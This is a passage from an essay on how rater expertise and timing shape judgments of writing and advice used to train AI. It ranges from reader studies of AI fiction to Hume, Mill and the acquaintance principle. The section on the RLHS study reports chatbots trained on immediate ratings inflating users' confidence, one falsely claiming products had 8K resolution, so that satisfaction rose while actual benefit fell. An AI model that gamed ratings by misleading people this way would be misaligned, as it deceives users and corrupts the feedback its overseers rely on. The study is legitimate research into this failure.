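The gap between trained and untrained readers is larger for fiction. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American master's programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and an outline of the content, and wrote up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. These models are old, so the experiment is a poor guide to how well AI writes now, but the difference between the readers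 is still informative.

Readers saw one human passage and one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they thought was better written. The trained readers were the 28 writers, none of whom judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online. For a second set of comparisons, Chakrabarty and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, giving it further training on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. The table gives the results for writing quality, with percentages calculated from the odds ratios.

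| Readers | AI text | Odds ratio for AI | Choices for AI | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| General | Prompted | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Trained | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The odds ratio compares the odds that readers chose the AI passage with the odds that they chose the human one. If *p* is the share of choices for AI,

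$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' preferences for human writing as six- to eight-fold, which makes them look stronger than they were. These figures come from odds ratios, and when readers choose between two passages, the odds ratio is the square of the odds of choosing one over the other. An odds ratio of 0.13 means they chose the human passage about 73% of the time, which is less than three to one.

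Trained and general readers still disagree enough to affect training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the trained readers' choices would give the prompted AI text a score about 1.0 below the human text, while the general readers' choices would put it about 0.3 above. A developer's choice of readers could therefore determine which text the training favors.

Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is zero for chance agreement. The general readers' kappa of 0.08 means that two of them shown the same pair would pick the same passage only about 55% of the time. The trained readers' kappa of 0.41 means that two of them would agree at least 70% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected general readers to agree less because their tastes are more diverse. Guessing could also explain part of the low figure, but not all of it, because pure guesswork would not have led them to favour the AI passages.

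The trained readers may have agreed more because they had learned to recognise good writing, or because they had learned the same rules. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, looked at the reasons the writers and 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and said more about narrative voice, imagery, syntax and the characters' inner lives.

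In one pair of passages, a trained reader praised the second for its idiosyncratic voice, full of internet slang, which conveyed a character's humour. A general reader found it too conversational, had to reread it, and preferred the first for its simple language. Both noticed the unusual voice but disagreed about whether it was good. Another general reader complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. The general readers may have taken "better written" to mean "clearer", in which case the two groups were answering somewhat different questions.

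The trained readers' judgments also show signs of shared schooling. Two of them separately faulted an imitation of Annie Ernaux for spelling out a class difference that the scene already showed. Their complaint applies "show, don't tell", a slogan of American writing programmes in the 1940s and 1950s. When Chakrabarty later interviewed the writers, one said that many students arrive at these programmes having read the same books, and another thought the programmes make writers sound alike, much as AI does. The rule may still be a good one, but 28 readers who learned it in similar classrooms provide less independent evidence for it than 28 who worked it out for themselves.

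The two groups differed in more than training. The trained readers had also written the human passages, so they had reason to want those passages to win. One of them said that "you want to always be picking the person". They also earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour, so the trained readers may have read more carefully. A fairer test of training would use trained readers who had not written any of the passages, with both groups paid at the same rate.

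Trained readers preferred the fine-tuned AI, so loyalty to human writers can't fully explain their choices. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It identified 97% of the prompted AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the prompted comparisons, trained readers were less likely to choose passages with higher Pangram scores. General readers showed no such aversion. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the effect among trained readers, and almost none after fine-tuning.

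The trained readers seem to have reacted partly to habits of chatbot prose that the others didn't notice or didn't mind. They may have learned to dislike these habits from reading chatbots' writing as well as from their teachers. All of them had taught, and one who often edited school essays felt able to spot the ones written by AI. Learning through exposure would resemble what happened with Kinkade's paintings, whose faults became more irritating the more often students saw them.

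The trained readers also agreed with one another more after fine-tuning (kappa rose from 0.41 to 0.67), even though their choices were split 58 to 42 between AI and human passages. This suggests they agreed about particular passages, regardless of who wrote them. Prejudice is therefore a less likely explanation for their agreement, although shared rules about good prose could still produce it.

### What the writers said when they learned the truth

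A few weeks after the comparisons, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the 28 writers. Before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs of passages. In ten pairs, another writer had preferred an AI passage to the one they had written, and in the other five, they had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's.

One writer realised that they had mostly looked for readability, much the same standard the general readers had used, and worried that they had chosen easier writing over more original writing. Several others lost confidence. One began to doubt their own grasp of language, and another expected to have to run all their students' work through AI detectors. Some decided that the worth of writing lies more in the thinking and experience that go into it than in the finished text.

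The interviews may have shaken the writers' confidence more than their record justified. Chakrabarty and Dhillon showed them only pairs in which the AI had won, so a writer who had chosen the human passage in most of the prompted comparisons saw none of those choices. Many also said they could no longer recognise AI text, but recognising good writing is a different skill, and a reader who picks the better of two passages has judged them well even if AI wrote it.

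Learning who wrote a passage does not change its words, so it is hard to say whether the writers' first or second judgment deserves more trust. The answer depends partly on whether authorship should count. With practical advice, the choice is often clearer because the user can find out whether the advice was true.

### Advice rated before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 200 people shopped with the help of a chatbot. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see which products met it. They could ask the chatbot about that feature or about prices. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the chatbot from one to five. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could keep or return it. Finally, all participants rated the chatbot again.

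Half of the participants used a chatbot that Liang and colleagues had trained on ratings given straight after the conversation. The other half used one trained on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome. The researchers also scored each participant's choice. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, and less if a cheaper one would have met the requirement.

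| Ratings used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Average benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given at once | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Given after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before the outcome, people were about equally happy with both chatbots. Afterwards, the first chatbot's average rating dropped by more than a point, while the second's hardly changed. The first chatbot's users would, on average, have been better off buying nothing, and their initial ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

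Liang and colleagues explain this by pointing out that an early rating contains a prediction. Suppose the right television is worth 1 to a shopper and the wrong one −1. If the chatbot persuades her that there is a 90% chance that a television has 8K resolution, she will expect a benefit of

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

If a shopper rates a chatbot before she knows whether the television it recommended has the feature she wants, her rating depends on what she expects. If the television lacks the feature, the actual benefit to her is negative. The chatbot can raise her rating by making her more confident, without finding her a better television, and training on such ratings rewards it for doing so. In simulated shopping conversations, shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while their actual benefit fell below zero. One trained chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution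 when neither did.

The proposed remedy, *hindsight simulation*, uses an AI model to predict what the user will do and what will result. The rater sees this prediction before giving a rating. The prediction may be wrong, but the model predicts the outcome of a purchase without relying on what the chatbot said about the product, so exaggerating does not raise the chatbot's rating.

The experiment is better evidence about ratings than about RLHF. People gave the ratings in the table, but Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots on data in which an AI model played both the shopper and the judge. Training on real people's immediate ratings might produce a less misleading chatbot if people are harder to fool than the model. Participants also learned the outcome from an on-screen message. Someone who had paid for the wrong television might be angrier, or might get used to the picture after a month.

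Still, there is good reason to prefer the later ratings here, because the shoppers' requirement stayed the same and only their knowledge of whether they had met it changed. Training in wine or fiction, by contrast, may change what a person wants from it.

Ratings given after the outcome is known can mislead when the outcome depends on luck. A doctor may recommend the treatment with the best odds, and the patient may get worse anyway. If the patient then gives the advice a low rating, he penalises a good recommendation. A developer could reduce this problem by averaging ratings from many patients who received the same advice, or by showing raters the range of likely outcomes instead of a single one.

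Much of what chatbots write has no later outcome that could prove a rater chose wrongly. A rater who preferred the rhymed goldfish poem can only check that choice by rereading the two poems, perhaps after reading many others.

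## The case for experienced judges: Hume and Mill

Suppose the rater does read many other poems, goes back to the two about the goldfish, and now prefers the one with the joke. David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), and John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), both gave reasons to trust her later choice over her earlier one. Hume asked which works of art are better, and Mill asked which pleasures are more worth having. Both relied on the preferences of people with the right experience, and expected those people to mostly agree.

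### Hume's argument

Hume tries to reconcile two common beliefs: that there is no arguing about taste, and that some people's taste is terrible. His argument has five steps.

1. Beauty is a matter of feeling. A belief about a fact can be false, because it concerns something outside the mind, but a feeling doesn't describe anything. If a thousand readers have a thousand different feelings about a poem, none of those feelings is false.
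2. Some verdicts are absurd all the same. John Ogilby was a minor poet of the seventeenth century. Ranking him level with John Milton is like saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. People treat all tastes as equal only when the works are close in merit.
3. A few works please people almost everywhere. Homer pleased Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he pleased Paris and London. Certain qualities must therefore suit the human mind.
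4. Many things can stop a person from feeling the pleasure that these qualities would normally give. The reader may be hurried, inexperienced or hostile to the author.
5. The standard of taste is therefore what people without such defects agree on, or in Hume's words "the joint verdict of such, wherever they are to be found".

Commentators call these people true judges. Their feelings are a better guide than other people's to what a work can do, though they are no truer. Hume compares beauty with colour. People call the colour a thing shows to a healthy eye in daylight its true colour, even if they believe colour exists only in the senses.

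Hume's second example of an absurd verdict is no longer convincing. He thought nobody could seriously consider John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison. Bunyan now has far more readers than Addison. His argument still holds, since it requires only that some verdicts be absurd, but Hume, though very well read, mistook the fashion of his own time for an obvious truth.

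### The five traits, and the key in the cask

A true judge has five traits, and Hume describes what goes wrong without each.

| Trait | What it involves | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | Noticing small qualities, even in a mixture | The judge responds only to what is obvious |
| Practice | Long acquaintance with one kind of art, and more than one look at each work | The verdict is confused and hesitant |
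| Comparison | Knowing works of many kinds and degrees of merit | The judge admires trivial merits |
| Freedom from prejudice | Taking the viewpoint of the intended audience and forgetting friendship or rivalry with the author | The judge's natural feelings are distorted |
| Good sense | Seeing how the parts fit together and what the work is for | The judge misses design and reasoning |

Hume wants judges to return to a work because the first reading is hurried, and because some showy writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. The students' response to Kinkade's paintings fits this pattern, since they liked the paintings less each time they saw them. Hume's rule against rivals as judges would have excluded the trained writers who compared AI passages with passages by their colleagues.

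To explain delicacy, Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them. When someone empties the cask, they find an old key at the bottom, tied to a leather thong.

Each man noticed something real that the others had missed, but neither noticed everything, which is a reason to want a joint verdict. Hume points out that their taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask and found the key, but they would have had a much harder time convincing the people laughing at them.

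Emptying a cask can prove a wine taster right, but a poem allows no such physical test, so Hume offers a substitute. The critic finds a quality that a doubter already dislikes when it appears alone and in a strong form, then shows that the disputed work contains a little of it. Suppose a reader finds a poem tedious because half its words are there only to fill out the rhymes. A critic can point to one such word in a poem she enjoys. If she had overlooked it, she has a reason, based on her own taste, to think the critic noticed more than she did.

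This method works only on people who share the critic's reaction to the plain case. A reader who enjoys padding in any quantity has no reason to accept the critic's verdict. The key proved that the wine contained iron, and everyone in the story already assumed that iron makes wine worse, but a critic of poetry can't rely on a shared assumption of this kind. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, argues that general rules of art have to supply this link between a quality and its effect on people. He imagines two visitors to the National Gallery looking at Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, where one disciple's far hand is too large. If both accept the rule about proportion, a visitor who spots the hand has shown some delicacy. Such rules have exceptions, and a hand of the wrong size may not be a fault in a cubist painting.

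### Differences that are nobody's fault

Hume did not expect true judges to agree about everything. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, because a young man responds more to love poetry and an older one to reflections on how to live. Readers also differ in how much ornament they like. People choose a favourite author much as they choose a friend, by similarity of temperament. Hume calls these preferences innocent and thinks no standard could settle disputes about them. A critic goes wrong only by refusing to see merit in any kind of writing except his favourite.

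Hume makes a similar allowance for customs. A modern reader may be less moved by a poem in which princesses fetch water and kings cook their own dinner, but Hume doesn't think this makes the poem worse. He does not extend this allowance to morals. If a poet describes cruelty without showing disapproval, Hume counts this as a real fault in the poem and thinks readers are right not to adjust their feelings to it.

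On this view, the rater could have chosen the rhymed goldfish poem for two very different reasons. If she enjoys rhyme by temperament, her choice is as blameless as a preference for Ovid. If she took the joke for a mistake, she chose as she did because she lacked practice, and a true judge's verdict should count for more than hers.

### Mill's test

Mill was defending utilitarianism, the view that actions are right so far as they promote happiness. Utilitarians defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and their critics called this a philosophy for pigs. Jeremy Bentham, the leading utilitarian of the generation before Mill, had measured pleasures only by their amount. Mill attributed to him the remark that the children's game of push-pin is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure.

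Mill replied that pleasures also differ in quality, and that people who know two pleasures can tell which is better. The more desirable pleasure is the one that all or almost all of those with experience of both decidedly prefer. He adds several conditions:

- The judges must be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures.
- They must not prefer one out of a sense of moral duty.
- The preference must be a settled one. People often give in to a temptation that they know to be worse for them.
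- If the judges disagree, the majority decides.

If the judges would not give up one pleasure for any amount of the other that they could enjoy, even though the one they prefer brings more discontent, Mill considers it so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters. He thinks it unquestionable that competent judges prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, such as intellect and imagination. He argues that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that fools are more satisfied. For Mill, it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and a fool who disagrees does so because he knows only one side of the question.

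Mill's test requires judges to have experienced both of the pleasures they compare. A rater who reads two poems on a screen has not necessarily done so, just as someone who reads a joke without getting it has not had the pleasure of the joke. Making sure that raters see both answers therefore doesn't make them competent judges.

Plato made a similar argument more than two thousand years before Mill, as Gibbs (1986) describes in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*. In the ninth book of the *Republic*, Plato divides the soul into three parts, each with its own pleasures. One part loves learning, another honour, and the third money and bodily satisfaction. People ruled by different parts each call their own life the most pleasant. Plato trusts the judgment of the lover of learning, who has experienced all three kinds of pleasure and is the best at reasoning about them. Gibbs finds one important difference,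 which is that Mill admits wise people may be less satisfied than fools. Mill answers that contentment is not the same as happiness, because someone with small desires can easily satisfy all of them and still miss most of what makes a human life happy.

### Do the judges discover value or create it?

Philosophers disagree about whether competent judges' preference for one pleasure over another is only evidence that it is better or is what makes it better. On the first view, one pleasure is already better and the judges are trying to find out which, much as a jury tries to find out whether a defendant committed the crime. On the second, the judges' preference makes the pleasure better in the way that votes in an election make the winner mayor.

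Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility* (2010), defends comparing both philosophers' judges to a jury. On his reading of Hume, one work is better than another because it is better suited to please human minds, and true judges are good at detecting this. When Mill says there can be no appeal from the competent judges, Saunders compares them to a country's highest court, which can still get a case wrong. He also argues that Mill must have thought the judges fallible, since Mill let the majority decide when they disagree. This argument is weaker, because elections are also decided by majority. A better reason for the jury comparison is that people who prefer one thing to another usually think they are responding to something about the thing they prefer.

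The choice of reading affects how a panel of judges should work. If there is a right answer to discover, several judges are better than one. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out by how much. Suppose each of *n* judges, where *n* is odd, has the same probability *p* of picking the better option, and they judge independently. The chance that the majority is right is

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

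If each judge independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Judges with similar schooling, like the trained writers, are not fully independent, so adding more of them helps less. The calculation doesn't apply if the judges' preference creates the value, because then the majority can't be mistaken.

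On the jury reading, Mill has to explain what the judges detect. Michael Hauskeller complains that "higher quality" is only a label for whatever the judges prefer. Mill's explanation is that people have a sense of dignity and feel that some pleasures are beneath them. But he also says that the better pleasure is better simply as a pleasure. A man might refuse to become a contented fool because it would be undignified, while believing that he would enjoy himself more as a fool.

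According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics*, commentators have a related dispute about whether Hume's true judges are perfect critics who never disagree or actual critics with unavoidable biases. Nobody could consult perfect critics, even though they would make a reliable standard. If Hume meant actual critics, someone has to identify them before asking for their opinions.

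### Finding the judges without already knowing the good works

The best-known objection to Hume is that nobody could identify the good critics he relies on. Peter Kivy described the problem as a circle in 1967: good works are those that good critics approve of, good critics are people with the five traits, and people with the five traits are those who approve of good works. Anyone who did not already know which works are good would therefore have no way to tell who the good critics are.

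Hume raises the problem himself and answers that whether someone has good sense or a delicate imagination is a question of fact. This is plausible for good sense and freedom from prejudice, which people show in many areas besides art. It is less plausible for delicacy, because a delicate critic has to notice the very qualities that make a work good or bad.

Windsor argues that Hume escapes the circle by starting with works that have pleased people in many countries for centuries, which historians can identify without deciding who the true judges are. Critics can study these works to find rules about which qualities tend to please. A person has delicacy if they can detect the same qualities in new works, where they appear in smaller amounts and mixed with others. The true judges can then assess works that are too recent to have been admired for centuries.

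Caravaggio is an awkward case for this reply. Windsor notes that Caravaggio's reputation collapsed in the mid-seventeenth century and recovered only in the early twentieth, largely thanks to the critic Roberto Longhi. Longhi's role suggests that lasting fame depends on critics after all. Windsor replies that it does not matter who first draws attention to a painting, as long as people in general come to admire it and keep admiring it.

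The mere exposure effect raises a more serious doubt about the test of time. If a few influential people choose what goes into books and museums, everyone else may grow to like those things through familiarity. Centuries of admiration would then partly reflect the original choice. The test is more convincing when a work wins admirers in places where nobody had promoted it.

Kivy also saw a regress in Hume's argument. Saying that a critic has good sense praises the critic as well as describing them, so a dispute about which poems are good becomes one about which critics are good. Hume thought everyone would agree that the five traits are valuable. Windsor doubts this and suggests that some dance music may be best appreciated by people too drunk for good sense. He proposes separate "worlds" of taste, each with its own admired works and its own marks of a good critic. That makes the theory more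 believable but less powerful. It could explain why one dance track is better than another, but it would give a lover of dance music no reason to prefer Homer.

### Trained taste and social class

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu would have asked who gets to become a true judge. In the 1960s he surveyed about 1,200 people in France about their tastes in music, painting, food and furniture. He reported in *Distinction* (1979) that these tastes closely followed class and education. For instance, highly educated people were much more likely to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, and manual workers were much more likely to choose Strauss's *Blue Danube*. Bourdieu argued that people with money and leisure absorb a certain taste at home and at school, come to regard it as a natural gift, and use it to look down on everyone else.

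Hume gives this charge some support. He writes that even the coarsest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration, and that people of delicate taste are easy to recognise in society. Windsor accepts that the works Hume holds up as excellent reflect a Western classical education, although Hume claims to speak of a universal beauty.

An ability can be real even if only the privileged have the chance to acquire it. Medical school is expensive, but a radiologist can still see a fracture that other people miss. Similarly, the key in the cask would have given the wine a taste of iron whatever the social standing of the two tasters. Bourdieu's objection is much stronger against the step from noticing something to preferring it. People could learn to hear the structure of a fugue and, in the same lessons, learn that their sort of people prefer fugues to waltzes.

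It also weakens Mill's claim that educated people would never agree to become ignorant. Mill concedes that this unwillingness may come from pride, though he prefers to call it dignity. If someone refuses because they would be ashamed to be among the uneducated, their refusal is poor evidence of which life has the better pleasures.

Hiding labels and authors would rule out deliberate snobbery, but Bourdieu thought that a class's tastes become second nature, so they could still affect judgments in a blind test. Comparing people who acquired the same skill in very different surroundings would be more informative. If a self-taught guitarist in a village and a conservatory graduate both came to prefer the same recordings, their shared preference would be hard to explain by class.

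### Books and chocolate

Kristin Schaupp argued in 2013 that Mill's evidence does not support his conclusion. Mill claims, without proof, that most people who know both sorts of pleasure prefer those of the higher faculties. Even if people would refuse to give up books for any amount of chocolate, they may simply want some of each.

A small example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a woman gets 10 units of pleasure from her first hour of reading in a week, then 8, 6, 4, 2 and finally nothing, and that hours spent eating chocolate please her in exactly the same way. With three hours of each, she gets

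$$(10+8+6)+(10+8+6)=48$$

With chocolate alone she can never get more than

$$10+8+6+4+2=30$$

She will therefore refuse to give up either reading or chocolate for any amount of the other. Such refusals don't prove superior quality, because if they did, each pleasure would be superior to the other.

Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill’s Qualitative Hedonism*, replies that this is the wrong comparison, because Mill's test sets some amount of one pleasure against some amount of the other, without offering both together. Given a choice between three hours of only reading and three hours of only chocolate, the woman in the example would have no preference, which is the correct result. Saunders concedes that Mill invited the misunderstanding by also comparing whole lives. An intelligent person who became a fool would lose many pleasures at once, so refusing to become one may show only a love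 of variety.

Saunders answers the complaint about missing proof by arguing that Mill was only trying to show that a utilitarian can consistently believe poetry is better than push-pin. Mill's opponents already believed it, but thought that utilitarians could not. Saunders also denies that a higher pleasure must outweigh any amount of a lower one. A reader who is tired of poetry may sensibly turn to chocolate cake, because the cake will give her much more pleasure.

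On this defence, Mill had a more modest aim than proof, so he can't be faulted for failing to prove his claim. But the defence does not help anyone who wants to use his test to find out which pleasures are better. Schaupp is right that the evidence is inconclusive for that purpose, because Mill reports what competent judges prefer without having asked any.

### Whether a trained judge still knows the simpler pleasure

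Even a proper survey of competent judges would run into a difficulty, because Mill requires them to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures, and the training Hume recommends may destroy one of those capacities. Hume says that a greatly inferior work is painful to someone who is used to the best. After a year of good poetry, the rater may wince at the rhymes she used to enjoy. When she now prefers the poem with the joke, she is comparing it with couplets she enjoys less than she once did.

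Saunders describes two people drinking sparkling wine. One likes the bubbles and the light-headed feeling. The other drinks slowly, savours the blend of flavours and thinks about what food would suit the wine. He uses the example to show that the same drink can give pleasures of different quality. But if the pleasures differ that much, the careful drinker may not know what the wine is like for the other drinker.

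Mill recognizes that people can lose the capacity to enjoy something, but he considers only the loss of higher pleasures. In many people, he writes, the capacity for nobler feelings dies like a delicate plant when their work and company give them no chance to use it. If they later choose idle pleasures, he does not count their choice, because they can no longer enjoy anything better. By the same rule, he should not count the choices of experts who have lost the ability to enjoy simple pleasures.

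One could reply that every expert was once a beginner and can remember it. Gibbs quotes Aristotle's remark that nobody would choose to keep a child's mind for life, however much they enjoyed what children enjoy. Adults have at least been children, though Socrates may never have been a fool. But adults recall childhood pleasures with adult tastes, and may now find them embarrassing. One could also reply that some experts keep their simple pleasures, like a chef who still loves chips. Such people come closest to Mill's description, although they may be unusual among experts in other ways too.

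Researchers could avoid relying on memory by asking people to record, throughout their training, how much they enjoy things. If training made the trained wine tasters harder on cheap wine, a person who takes a course may come to enjoy an ordinary glass less.

### Why anyone else should care what experts enjoy

In 2002 the philosopher Jerrold Levinson described what he called the real problem with Hume's theory. Suppose true judges exist, everyone can identify them, and they all get more from Mozart than from Radiohead. A man who loves Radiohead could accept all this and still ask why the judges' enjoyment should matter to him.

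Levinson's answer resembles Mill's test. Works that have lasted for centuries can give unusually rewarding experiences, and ideal critics are those able to have those experiences in full. They also know lesser works, so their preference is a sign of which experiences are more worth having. The Radiohead fan therefore has reason to think he is missing something and to try to develop his taste. The strength of this answer depends on how well the critics know what he already enjoys.

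Levinson later worried that, on his own view, people who perfected their taste would all end up with the same one. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, examines his attempts to answer this worry. Levinson had pointed out that ideal critics would still differ in how they had arrived at their taste. Riggle objects that a person's past preferences are not part of their present taste. Levinson had also said that critics could have different favourites among equally good works, and could experience the same work differently. Riggle doubts that such small differences would give anyone a distinctive taste, given that the critics would agree on the value of everything. He also wonders whether being distinctive matters, since most people are pleased to meet someone who loves the same music.

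*On the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2015) offers what Riggle considers a better reason to resist the critics. He imagines Oliver, who loves Proust, Radiohead and the painter Giorgio Morandi, and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic named Oscar urges Oliver to perfect his taste so that he can appreciate everything of value. Oliver hesitates because the works he loves are tied to his ideals and his sense of who he is, and he might lose them if he became a different sort of listener. Love of this kind also makes people less interested in looking elsewhere. The American painter Charles Burchfield wrote that the countryside around his home was all the beauty he wanted, and that he did not envy the Italians their skies.

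Riggle objects to treating ideal critics as a model of how everyone should live with art. He accepts that they may be a fair standard for settling disputes about which work is better. He also does not claim that people should always keep what they love, since an attachment may rest on a mistake or on an ideal that is not worth having.

Levinson could agree with much of this and still say that Oliver should give Mozart a few evenings. The critics' enjoyment is a good reason to try something, because trying takes little time, but a much weaker reason to spend years acquiring their taste. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on whether Oliver would come to hear what they hear, what else he could do with the time, and how much he would still enjoy Radiohead afterwards. He could accept everything the critics say about Mozart and still not know any of this.

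A critic can at least help people see what they have missed. Hume observes that many readers who would overlook a fine touch enjoy it once someone points it out. A critic could explain the joke in the looser goldfish poem to the rater. If she laughs and changes her choice, her first choice depended on a misunderstanding. If she gets the joke and still prefers the couplets, the critic has nothing more to point out, and her preference may be as innocent as a young man's love of Ovid. The father who needs a verse for his daughter's birthday card could agree that the poem with the joke is better and still have good reason to choose the one that rhymes.

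## Whether value can be judged without first-hand experience

A critic who explains the joke in the goldfish poem gives the rater a reason to read it again. Suppose that instead, with forty pairs left, she trusts the critic and picks that poem without reading either one. She may well have picked the better poem, but many philosophers would deny that she had judged it, and some would deny that she even knew it was better. She could fix this by reading two short poems. A rater who has never lost anyone can't make up for her lack of experience so easily when she compares two pieces of advice about grief.

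### Wollheim's principle

The British philosopher Richard Wollheim made two claims about judgements of aesthetic value, together known as the *acquaintance principle*. He held that these judgements "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that, except within narrow limits, people cannot get them from *testimony*, which means taking someone else's word for it.

A judgement of beauty can pass from one person to another even if the second person has never experienced the thing first-hand. In *Aesthetic Acquaintance*, Lopes gives the example of walking the Nakasendo, an old highway in Japan, and then showing a photograph of it to a friend who has never been there. The friend can see the twists and turns that make the road beautiful, but could not see them if Lopes only said that it was beautiful. To allow for cases like this, Hopkins (2006), in *How to Form Aesthetic Belief*,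 amends the principle that aesthetic judgement requires first-hand experience so that seeing a picture of the thing is enough.

Wollheim expressly excluded moral knowledge from his principle. A juror can judge that a murder was wrong without having watched it. Extending the principle from poems to conduct therefore requires a separate argument.

### Why a second-hand verdict seems odd

Lopes quotes a story by the philosopher Alan Tormey, who imagines telling a friend that a fresco in Mantua is better than those of Perugino and Pinturicchio. The friend is surprised, not having heard that Tormey had been to Italy. Tormey feels caught out when he has to admit that he hasn't, and that he got his opinion from somebody else. People don't react this way when they admit to having learned an ordinary fact from someone else. In *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, Nanay (2025)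 gives the example of his belief that Moroni is the capital of the Comoros, which he got from a friend who had only read it somewhere.

One explanation is that beauty depends on fine detail, which words cannot fully convey. Lopes gives the equation of a graceful curve:

$$y(x^2 + a^2) = a^3$$

Someone could use a curve's equation to work out its height at every point and still not know that it is graceful. She could plot the curve to find out, but then she would be seeing it first-hand. Descriptions of poems leave out far more than an equation does. For example, "loosely rhymed, with a joke about memory" fits both good and bad poems.

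Sauchelli's *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (2023) makes the related argument that two landscapes can both be beautiful, each in its own way, and that language is usually too coarse to capture which way. This is a good reason to think that nobody can learn from a review exactly how a poem is moving, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody can learn *that* it is moving. If a neighbour tells me her new car is red, I know that it isn't blue, even though I may not know the shade.

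### Reviews and conceptual art

People often act on other people's aesthetic opinions. Lopes, for example, chooses films, music and exhibitions this way. A defender of the principle that judging value requires first-hand experience can reply that someone who goes to a film on a friend's recommendation does not yet believe it is good, only that she would find it good if she saw it. Lopes answers by comparing the film to a ball hidden in an urn. If you believe that you would see a black ball if you looked, you have grounds to believe that the ball is black. On Lopes's reasoning, someone who believes she would find a film good likewise has grounds to believe that it is good.

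Lopes's solution is to separate belief from judgement. People can *believe* that a road is beautiful on a friend's word, and plan a holiday around that belief, but to *judge* it beautiful they have to see the features that seem to make it so. This explains what went wrong for Tormey, whose friend took him to be offering a critic's judgement when he had only a belief.

Conceptual art seems to be a harder case. Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* is a urinal that he presented as a sculpture, and many people feel able to assess it without having seen it. Louise Hanson argued in 2015 that such works can be judged from a description. Sauchelli replies that people can learn from a book that *Fountain* changed the history of art, but that this is not a judgement about its beauty or elegance. Sauchelli also replies that if a work consists partly of an idea, a good description may acquaint people with it,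 much as a translation acquaints English readers with Thomas Mann's *Death in Venice*. This second reply makes the principle less restrictive, because it counts more things as experience of a work.

### Knowledge that people should not use

Opponents of the principle see no reason why a reader couldn't learn from an honest critic that a poem is good, if it is good and the critic knows it. Critics can be snobbish and often disagree, but juries learn from witnesses to car accidents, who can also be biased and disagree.

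Hopkins points out that this question is a problem for only one version of the principle. If defenders mean that testimony never makes aesthetic knowledge *available*, they must explain why it fails here when it works elsewhere. But they may instead mean that testimony does give people this knowledge, and that people ought not to *use* it in forming aesthetic beliefs. Similarly, someone who looks up the answers to a crossword knows them but hasn't solved the puzzle.

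If the developer wants to know which poem is better, the answer the rater copied from a good critic may be more accurate than her own would have been. But it is worthless for learning which poem she prefers. If a hundred raters copy the same critic, the developer will also count one person's judgment a hundred times, and could not detect this from any single answer.

Sauchelli defends a version of the principle that says some people cannot get the knowledge from testimony at all. Jon Robson had objected that learning that a piece of music is a requiem, and not a lullaby, gives people some idea of how it is beautiful. Sauchelli replies that this works only for people who have already heard solemn music, and compares anyone who hasn't experienced solemnity to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical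 fact about colour, but she still learns what it is like to see red when she first sees something red. Similarly, someone who had never experienced solemnity would lack part of the concept, and could repeat that a requiem is solemn without properly understanding it.

This is persuasive, but it supports a weaker requirement than Wollheim's. People need to have experienced solemnity somewhere, though not necessarily in the piece they are judging. A rater who has enjoyed other jokes in verse could still take a critic's word about the goldfish poem. Sauchelli accepts that Robson's objection might defeat the stricter requirement that people experience the object itself.

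### Whether imagination can stand in for experience

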